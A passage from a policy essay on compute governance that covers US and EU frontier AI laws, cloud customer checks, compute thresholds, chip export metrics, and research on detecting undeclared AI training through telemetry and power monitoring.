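Other critics think the act requires too little. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects to the word "periodic" in the option for on-site audits. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, so Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. Rehman claims no legal expertise and was commenting on the committee's March version, but the June version has the same wording. Foster's example of the emptied data centre in Singapore shows that the concern is realistic. But "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, and Commerce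 could require them in its regulations.

Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long. If the act became law in December 2026, the basic requirement might not apply until December 2027. Commerce would have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and could then take until the end of 2030 to require them. These are maximum periods, and Rehman urges Americans to press Commerce to move faster.

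Foster told MIT Technology Review about plans for a stricter bill in 2027. It would require the operating licences Foster favours and have them verified before an advanced GPU could connect.

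## Reports on clusters, training runs and cloud customers

A government can learn who is training large models without adding anything to the chips, by requiring developers to report their training runs, owners to report their clusters, and cloud companies to identify their customers. These duties cover chips that companies already own, and they can start as soon as a law takes effect. But they rely on fines and courts, so they do little about anyone determined to stay hidden.

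### The American order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report to the government. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report on the training, on who held the finished parameters and how these were protected, and on the results of safety tests. The threshold was lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

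Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single data centre, were joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Even specialists confuse this threshold, which is a speed, with the threshold for training runs, which is a total number of operations. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) mistakenly gives the EU's training threshold as 10^25 operations per second, a speed that would take ten billion H100s.

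At 10^15 operations per second per chip, a cluster would need 100,000 H100s to reach the cluster limit, or about 50,000 if the owner counted the chips' faster 8-bit arithmetic. The 32,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples falls below both figures, yet it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Its user would have had to report that run even though its owner wouldn't have had to report the cluster.

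The Commerce Department proposed two sets of rules in 2024 to carry out the order. The first, published in January, would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It would also have let the department restrict or ban accounts linked to such attacks.

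In September the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in which a company would have had to say whether it had exceeded either of the order's main limits or planned to within six months. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal raised the link-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second, and the department expected no more than 15 companies to have to report. The proposal gave officials no power to refuse a training run.

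President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had made either proposal final. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which includes it in a list of revoked orders. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) reprints Order 14148 with a letter in which Trump tells Congress the same thing. Ansari attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. But Order 14179, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110" and directs officials to review what agencies had done under it.

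The quarterly reports lost their main basis when the 2023 order was revoked. The cloud proposal also rested on an order from Trump's first term and on a national emergency over cyberattacks, which he says in his letter is still in effect. The 2023 order showed how to write a reporting requirement. Ansari thinks it also showed that governments can administer one, but the quarterly system never started, and nobody tested whether companies' figures were complete.

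### The law in Europe and three American states

Four laws impose duties on developers of the largest models, though two don't take effect until January 2027. None of the four requires developers to get permission before training a model.

| Law | In effect | What it covers | Power to refuse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 | The model, if training took more than 10^25 operations | None, but the European Commission can have a model taken off the EU market |
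| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | None |

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act then presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", though the developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as how many people use it. Developers of designated models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of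 up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

SB 53 requires every developer above its compute threshold to publish a report when it releases a new model. The developer must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Larger companies must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

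The New York law requires large developers to register with the state and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Those audits could make regulators less reliant on developers' own figures, but how much less will depend on whether auditors examine records of chip use or only the company's safety documents.

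None of the four laws covers the cluster itself, so a company that owns 100,000 accelerators and rents them all out does not have to report anything under them. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of clusters above 10^20 operations per second to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

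### Who is renting the chips

A know-your-customer rule would cover developers who rent computing power. As Ansari describes it, a cloud company would find out who owns and runs the customer's business and what the customer wants the chips for. The company could also add up each customer's chip-hours and alert officials when the total reached a set fraction of a legal threshold. It already records chip-hours for billing, so it wouldn't need to see the customer's code or data.

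A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. If cloud companies flagged any customer who used a quarter of that, or 17 million, a customer who divided the run equally between five companies would use 14 million at each and not be flagged. The slower links between sites would raise the cost but wouldn't prevent this. The companies could detect the split run by pooling their totals, but they would have to share confidential customer information with competitors. The pooled totals would still leave out developers who own their chips.

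Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to resist such checks even when the information collected isn't private. They want to know who would do the checking and how officials would keep the records secure, and they recommend collecting as little as possible. Some allies also distrust American motives. According to Bernabei and colleagues, France's AI Commission complained that the 2023 order strengthened American dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere.

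Export controls give the United States another reason to identify cloud customers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department doesn't treat cloud services as exports, so a Chinese company that can't legally buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one. The bill, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled items and punish violations.

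*US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, says the bill authorises controls where the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the bill more broadly, as a ban on unlicensed foreign access. Under the narrower reading, which other accounts share, Commerce would still have to decide which customers and chips need a licence. It could refuse a foreign customer access to a chip for any purpose, including training, but the bill creates no general power over training in the United States.

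Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports giving Commerce this authority but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill had not become law by late June 2026, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. A licence requirement can only work if the cloud company knows who is behind an account. Otherwise, a Chinese developer could rent through a shell company in another country. Commerce proposed identity checks in 2024 but never finalised them.

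The Cloud Security Act, introduced on 26 June 2026, is milder. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). This could help a company that already has suspicions, but it would give no new reason to investigate to a company that would rather not know about its customers.

### Bills that would require permission

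Some members of Congress want the government to do more than collect reports. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced systems and recommend a permanent form of federal oversight within 360 days. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the department's plan would have to include proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud inputs. The department could also consider nationalisation as part of the evaluation, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, which supports the bill. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safety legislation.

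Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban any AI system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary from three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described a broader ban that included systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks.

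The bill would also immediately pause development of systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Unlike the four laws already passed, the bill would let an authority refuse permission to train. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

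The pause would affect far more than a few secret projects. A developer could reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days with 3,200 H100s, which would cost about $110 million at their launch price. Colossus 2 could do it in under five hours. Epoch AI counted dozens of models that had passed that level by mid-2025.

The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that description, the bill would outlaw models that leading companies already have. The magazine also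 objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

That reading of the text is persuasive, although the sponsors may not consider the result a mistake. They want to stop the industry's current course, and under their summary the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from existing systems. But the list would make the law very hard to apply, because a laboratory can estimate a run's FLOP in advance but often has to train and test a model to learn whether it can deceive people.

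Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let companies continue when their own leaders admit they are losing control. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, support the Sanders-Casar bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) replies that a ban would delay medical and scientific progress and keep costs high for families. The AI researcher Gary Marcus is closer to the sponsors. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he favours an AI agency and would consider a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would take effect without them.

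In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Reason notes that the September bill uses that term once and doesn't define it. A narrower bill would therefore need a definition that distinguishes recursive self-improvement from the programming help AI companies already get from their own models.

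### Why compute thresholds age

A compute threshold is a practical first filter, but a fixed one soon goes out of date. Because frontier training runs keep growing, it catches more models every year, including many no longer near the frontier. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26.

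Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that pace continued after October 2023, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order would need about 27 times less by December 2026:

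10^26 ÷ 2^(38 months ÷ 8 months) ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is below even the EU's threshold. About 1,200 H100s, instead of 32,000, could do the work in 90 days. The longest halving time in the range gives 1.5 × 10^25, and the shortest gives about 5 × 10^23.

A threshold may lose its meaning more slowly for a small laboratory than these estimates suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations and found that much of the measured gain came from methods that help more as models get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They concluded that progress for small models had been much slower than earlier work assumed.

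Developers have also changed how they use compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Much of the compute goes to generating attempts, which the usual formula of 6 × parameters × training tokens leaves out. If a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on the best tenth, generation takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP and training takes 6 × 10^23. Counting generation therefore makes the total more than four times as high. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold, and the EU also counts compute used to produce synthetic training data, but a regulator still has to decide which attempts count toward which model.

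No compute threshold in these laws counts the computation a finished model does to answer a question. A 100-billion-parameter model needs about 10^14 FLOP to write 500 tokens, but about 10^17, a thousand times as much, if it first reasons for 500,000 tokens. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract puzzles, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent at a lower compute setting and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute. The model's training total was the same in both cases, so a regulator looking only at that total would miss the difference.

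Defenders of thresholds reply that lawmakers can update them. The AI Act lets the Commission change the EU's threshold as technology develops, though it has no formula for doing so automatically. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. California's technology department must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but the legislature has to adopt them. A regulator could also set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run would apply to a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

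Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. To cover only the leading developers, it has to rise with their spending, but to keep covering models with a fixed dangerous ability, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Raising the EU's limit to 10^26 operations would exempt many developers, but it would also let more capable models stay below the limit if they were trained efficiently.

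The American states partly avoid the problem by also considering a company's revenue. Revenue is easier to check than FLOP because companies already keep audited accounts, and the test exempts universities and small firms. But it can also exempt a well-funded company with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without releasing a product. A company like that could train a model above 10^26 FLOP without having to publish a safety framework under SB 53, although it would have to report critical incidents.

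## Separating AI training from ordinary computing

Any control on AI training must define the computing it restricts, because weather services, film studios, banks and gamers use the same kinds of chip. A rule can define it by chip speed, cluster size, or signs that the machines are training a model.

### Speed limits for chips

US export rules sort AI chips mainly by a score called total processing performance. To calculate it, an exporter takes the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplies it by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

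989 × 16 = 15,824

The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its score stays the same. If a chip's score differs between number formats, the highest score counts.

The October 2023 rule requires a licence to export chips with a score of 4,800 or more to China and certain other countries. To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips instead, the Commerce Department added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a score as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92. Less dense data-centre chips fall into a second controlled band once their score reaches 2,400.

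Gaming cards get a partial exemption. If the maker neither designed nor marketed a chip for data centres, the density test doesn't apply, but the limit of 4,800 still does. Several products have landed very close to these lines, some of them by design:

| Chip | Approximate score | Position under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, for data centres | 15,800 | More than three times the main limit |
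| AMD MI250X, for scientific supercomputers | 6,100 | Above the main limit |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card | 5,300 | Above the main limit |
| Nvidia RTX 5090D, a gaming card for China | 4,750 | 1 per cent below the main limit |
| Nvidia RTX 4090D, a gaming card for China | 4,700 | 2 per cent below the main limit |
| Nvidia H20, a data-centre chip for China | 2,370 | 1 per cent below the second band |

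The RTX 4090D has a density of about 7.7, so Nvidia would need a licence to export the same chip if it were sold as a data-centre product. But buyers decide how the chip is used, and Chinese workshops have refitted RTX 4090s with extra memory and server-style coolers for AI work. With the RTX 5090D, Nvidia cut the speed of AI arithmetic by about 29 per cent and left the graphics hardware largely unchanged, which shows that a maker can sometimes lower the score without spoiling the product for its intended customers.

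Scientific chips get no such exemption. Simulations of fluids or nuclear reactions often need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors would build up over millions of steps. The MI250X can do about 96 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 6,100 regardless of its speed at AI. An older American measure for whole computers, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, so it rates scientific machines highly and gaming cards very low. Neither measure separates scientific computing from AI, since the leading scientific chips are also good at AI.

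The limits have changed several times. The first rule, in October 2022, applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. The RTX 4090, which went on sale within days of the rule, scored higher than the A100, the 2020 data-centre chip at which the rule was aimed, but was exempt because it lacked fast links. Nvidia also responded to the rule with versions of its data-centre chips that had slower links, and a year after the first rule the department dropped the link test. In January 2026 it began considering licences for China case by case for chips that score below 21,000, as the H100 does, and meet a limit on memory speed and other conditions.

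### The desktop that counted as a supercomputer

American officials faced the same problem in the 1990s. They rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1993 the Clinton administration redefined a supercomputer as a machine of 2,000 MTOPS or more, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). In 1999 Apple sold a desktop computer that met this definition.

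The computer was the Power Mac G4. Dan Hoydysh (1999), a computer industry lobbyist, told Congress in October 1999 that the 450 MHz model rated 2,775 MTOPS and a home computer in IBM's Aptiva line rated 2,130. Hoydysh represented companies that wanted looser rules, but the government had said much the same that summer. In a briefing posted by the Bureau of Export Administration, President Clinton's chief of staff, John Podesta, said that a laptop costing a few thousand dollars would pass 2,000 MTOPS by the autumn.

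Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes the result as a ban on sales in 50 countries, which Apple used in its advertising, but the rules were milder for most buyers. The main restrictions applied to a group of countries that included China, India, Pakistan and the former Soviet Union. A company selling a G4 to a civilian there had to notify the US government, which had 10 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence. A sale to a military buyer always needed one. The United States maintained what amounted to an embargo on only a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, and that covered computers of nearly any speed.

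President Clinton had announced a higher limit on 1 July 1999, before the G4 went on sale. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) says the security agencies had looked for a speed that separated militarily useful computers from the rest and found none. The administration therefore chose a limit it thought it could enforce. It judged that computers up to 6,500 MTOPS were too widely available to control, and raised the notification and military licence limits to that level. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised Microprocessor Rules* (1999) applied the same reasoning to individual processors and raised their limit from 1,200 to 1,900 MTOPS.

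Congress had given itself six months to review changes to the notification limit, so the increase did not take effect until 23 January 2000, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). Hoydysh complained that computer makers typically replaced their products every three months. Intel's Pentium III Xeon had become almost 50 per cent faster in the six months before the hearing, and Intel expected a server with two of its next processors to reach about 11,000 MTOPS in 2000, well over the new limit. In *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export*, IBM's chief executive, Lou Gerstner, welcomed one of these increases but called it "only a short-term fix".

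The G4 is more comparable to gaming cards than to data-centre AI chips. It was a mass-market computer, whereas an H100 costs as much as a car and comes from one of very few suppliers, so officials can keep a limit on data-centre chips in place for longer. Gaming cards reached the 2022 limit almost as soon as it existed, and if regulators leave the limit unchanged, it will cover more of them with each generation.

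### Large clusters that don't train AI

A rule based on cluster size doesn't affect the owner of a single fast card. How many other people it affects depends on the threshold. El Capitan, the supercomputer that the Lawrence Livermore laboratory uses to simulate nuclear weapons, has about 44,500 accelerators, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its total of 4.4 × 10^19 operations per second is less than half the cluster threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. A threshold that high would exempt almost all scientific computing.

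A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes the lowest threshold, requiring registration of clusters above 16 H100s' worth of computing or 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. By the figures in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), a single server with eight of Nvidia's later B200 chips counts as about 18 H100s, so a university chemistry department could cross the threshold by buying one server.

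Many rules add a test of link speed, on the theory that AI training needs unusually fast connections. The test does separate AI from some other large jobs:

- A film studio's computers can each render a different frame, and a frame doesn't depend on the others. The machines exchange very little data while they work.
- A bank estimating its possible losses simulates many thousands of paths that prices might take. Each path is a separate calculation, and the bank combines the results at the end.
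- A weather service divides the atmosphere into a grid and gives each chip a region. Air moves between regions, so neighbouring chips have to exchange data at every time step, often for less than a minute of simulated weather.
- Physicists and chemists who simulate materials, plasmas or large molecules divide up space in a similar way and have the same need for constant exchange.

A link test would therefore exempt most rendering and finance, but it would catch weather and physics simulations, which depend on fast links for the same reason AI training does. It might also catch some banks and studios, because rules of this kind are usually based on the links a machine has, whether or not its owner uses them, and standard eight-GPU servers come with very fast ones.

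### Training across separate sites

A size limit also fails if a developer can split a training run among clusters that are each below it. In ordinary training, all the chips combine their corrections to the model after every step. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, does this much less often. Each site trains a complete copy of the model alone for many steps. The sites then combine their changes, and each continues from the combined version.

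Sites can greatly reduce the time their chips spend waiting by exchanging changes to the model less often. For a model with 80 billion parameters, a full set of changes in 16-bit numbers is 160 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 51 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, the link limit in MIRI's draft. If each training step takes 10 seconds, the chips spend 84 per cent of their time waiting when the sites exchange changes after every step, but only about 5 per cent when they exchange after every 100. Parshall concludes that the 25-gigabit limit would hardly hinder an evader except at the smallest sites, and considers it impossible to enforce when the equipment is sold.

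Limits on memory are a bigger obstacle, because each site has to hold the whole model. Training typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a site with 1,280 gigabytes could train a model of at most about 80 billion parameters. A developer could partly make up for the small size by training the model on more text, but that would take more computing.

By 2026 developers had shown that training across sites works, but the public examples leave a gap between two extremes. Google and OpenAI have each trained a leading model across several enormous data centres with excellent connections. The start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model in late 2024 on machines spread over three continents, using a trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of a run of 10^26. Parshall says that the exact penalty for splitting a frontier-scale run across sites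 isn't known, and relies on a simulator in which extra sites usually add little to the computing required. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that developers will be able to train large models across sites with minimal losses. This is a deliberately pessimistic assumption for planning, so it isn't evidence that anyone has done it.

If it does work, a developer could in principle replace the 32,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples with 2,000 sites of 16 H100s each. Each site would be small enough to look like an ordinary company's computers, although having so many sites would also give inspectors more chances to find one.

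### Recognising training from a chip's signals

Because speed and size are such poor indicators of a job's purpose, some proposals would have a program classify jobs by their behaviour. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, points out that many cloud companies already collect the data this would require, because they use it to keep their services running. They can see how busy the chips are and how much data passes between servers.

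The best-known result in this field is a classifier that reached 95 per cent accuracy on records from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published the labelled records in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. The records give seven measurements for each GPU: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is free and how much is in use, the temperatures of the chip and its memory, and the power it draws. A classifier must identify the job from about a minute of these readings.

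Tang and colleagues' own best program was right 93 per cent of the time on readings from the middle of a job. The best result on readings from the first minute was 83 per cent, possibly because loading data looks much the same for every model. In another 2022 paper, Tang's co-author Matthew Weiss and colleagues reached 95 per cent, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*.

Ansari's 95 per cent measures how often the classifiers correctly identified which of 26 types of neural network was running, such as a particular image model or language model. Ansari presents it as accuracy in identifying AI training, but all 3,430 labelled jobs were AI training, so the classifiers were never tested on telling a neural network from other computing, such as a weather forecast. The result is good evidence that different programs leave different traces in a chip's readings, but it gives no false-alarm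 rate for ordinary computing.

*Governing Through the Cloud* also urges caution because researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, with standard software on a few kinds of machine, and real customers are far more varied. It warns that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

### When the developer disguises the job

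In April 2026, Ansari found no systematic test of these classifiers against people trying to fool them. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, including AI training, finished models answering queries, scientific calculations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier used nine measurements taken once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. It correctly identified whether a GPU was training a model 98.2 per cent of the time, and it wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work.

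Rahman and Tajdari then acted as both evader and detector for five rounds. As evaders, they slowed the chips down, imitated cryptocurrency mining, and hid short bursts of training in long stretches of answering queries. After each round, they retrained the classifier on the new tricks. In the last round, the evader ran a copy of the classifier during the job and trained only while the copy rated training as unlikely. Tactics like this escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time. Once the classifier had learned from some of them, it caught between 43 and 87 per cent of jobs that used a related trick it hadn't seen.

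Physical constraints make training somewhat easier to detect. Training uses about three times as much energy per token as running the model, because the chips also have to work out corrections to the model. An evader can spread this extra energy use over time but can't avoid it. Communication between chips gives further clues, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised jobs that used several GPUs. However, those jobs used at most eight GPUs, far fewer than a frontier training run.

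This works only if the readings are genuine. A cloud company can trust what its own machines report about a customer, but a regulator checking the company can't, because whoever controls the software could replay old readings from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their method needs protected hardware to take and sign the readings.

A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and measured the current about 10 million times a second. Their classifier used five-second recordings to sort jobs into training, running a finished model, and non-AI work, with 97 per cent accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current when the chip updated the model's parameters. The current drops because this step mostly moves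 data in and out of memory.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, which cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. The classifier detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time, even when it had not been trained on examples of that disguise. It detected the fourth, which updates only a small add-on to the model and hides the updates among ordinary queries, 48 to 88 per cent of the time. An extra rule to detect the drop in current raised this to at least 98 per cent but caused some new false alarms on held-out recordings.

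Both studies are weakest in their choice of non-AI jobs. Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 non-AI jobs were mostly short routines, such as sorting a list or multiplying matrices, and their equipment covered a single chip. Neither study ran a weather model across thousands of accelerators, which is the kind of job a regulator would most need the classifier not to mistake for AI training.

### What power and heat reveal

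A regulator with no access to the servers could still measure the electricity entering the building. A large training run draws a lot of power around the clock. Ansari's example is BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. But climate simulations, molecular simulations and financial models can run around the clock too. Ansari's review found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

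The amount of power a site uses does not, by itself, reliably show what the site is for. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and finds that a steady load of that size does not mark a site as AI. An owner can also keep electricity use off the utility's records by generating power privately. Infrared cameras on satellites or aircraft can find an undeclared data centre by its heat, but inspectors can learn little from that heat about the work inside, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat whatever it is calculating.

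The pattern of electricity use over the day is more helpful for finding small hidden sites. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s and their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, which practically rules out hiding them in a home. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, but most of them use much less at night, while a training site runs day and night. Parshall looked for buildings that averaged over 50 kilowatts and whose use stayed nearly constant. These made up 6 of the 796 buildings in one collection of measurements, but only about 8 of the 492,000 in a model meant to represent the whole country. The first proportion would give about 3,700 false alarms to investigate nationally, so the two sources disagree by a factor of several hundred.

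Someone could evade this test by hiding the chips inside a factory or hospital that uses at least five times as much power as the chips do. Parshall thinks finding such sites would require physical inspections, in many scenarios about as many as the 30,000 or so that American workplace-safety officials carry out each year.

Faster meters can detect the rhythm of training. The chips in a cluster compute together, then draw less power while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this cycle even as it speeds up and slows down, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. On simulated data, the program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

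At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute period, an innocent data centre would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a method that accumulates evidence over the whole day, with a target of one false alarm per thousand innocent runs. It caught 87 per cent of runs that used the best disguise they found, which was to vary the amount of work in each cycle. In a small experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model to the same standard.

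These are the false-alarm figures that Ansari had found missing, but they come from a simulation in which the innocent data centre mainly ran AI models for customers. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other repetitive jobs could set off the detector. A weather model could plausibly do so, because its chips also alternate between computing and exchanging data. The owner might also install batteries that smooth out the rhythm, and could have an innocent reason, since electricity companies dislike rapid swings in demand.

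A power meter also can't measure how much computing took place. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same researchers measured these effects on A100 chips. In the worst case, even a perfect meter couldn't rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's full capacity in its declared number format. If the inspector could also repeat the declared work and restrict how the machine ran, the possible hidden share fell to about 6 per cent.

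### How many alarms would be true

A classifier with accuracy in the high nineties can still produce mostly false alarms, because undeclared training is likely to be rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 large jobs are undeclared training, and that a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job. It correctly flags 95 of the 100 training jobs, but it also flags 5 per cent of the other 99,900 jobs, which adds 4,995 false alarms.

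95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) ≈ 0.019

Only about 2 per cent of the alarms are true, so an official who acted on one without further checks would almost always be wrong.

A second check on the flagged jobs changes this considerably. If it's also right 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes have nothing to do with those of the first check, the numbers are:

| Checks passed through | Training jobs still flagged | Innocent jobs still flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
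|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Two | 90 | 250 | 27% |
| Three | 86 | 12 | 87% |

Each extra check also wrongly clears some rule-breaking jobs, since passing any one check is enough to clear a job. After three checks, 14 of the 100 rule-breaking jobs have been wrongly cleared.

The assumption that the two checks make unrelated mistakes matters a great deal. If the first check looks at a chip's power readings and the second at the building's power supply, a simulation that resembles training is likely to fool both. Suppose that 1,000 of the 4,995 innocent jobs resemble training so closely that the second check flags every one. About 1,200 false alarms then remain alongside the 90 true ones, so only 7 per cent of the alarms are true. A useful second check has to rely on different evidence, such as the customer's records, staff interviews, or the results of rerunning part of the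 job.

A better classifier also helps. With the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, a classifier would flag 99 training jobs and about 3,060 other jobs, so about 3 per cent of alarms would be correct. With the rates Kimpson and colleagues got from a full day of simulated readings, it would flag 87 training jobs and about 100 other jobs, so nearly half the alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate matters much more here than the detection rate because other jobs outnumber training jobs by about a thousand to one.

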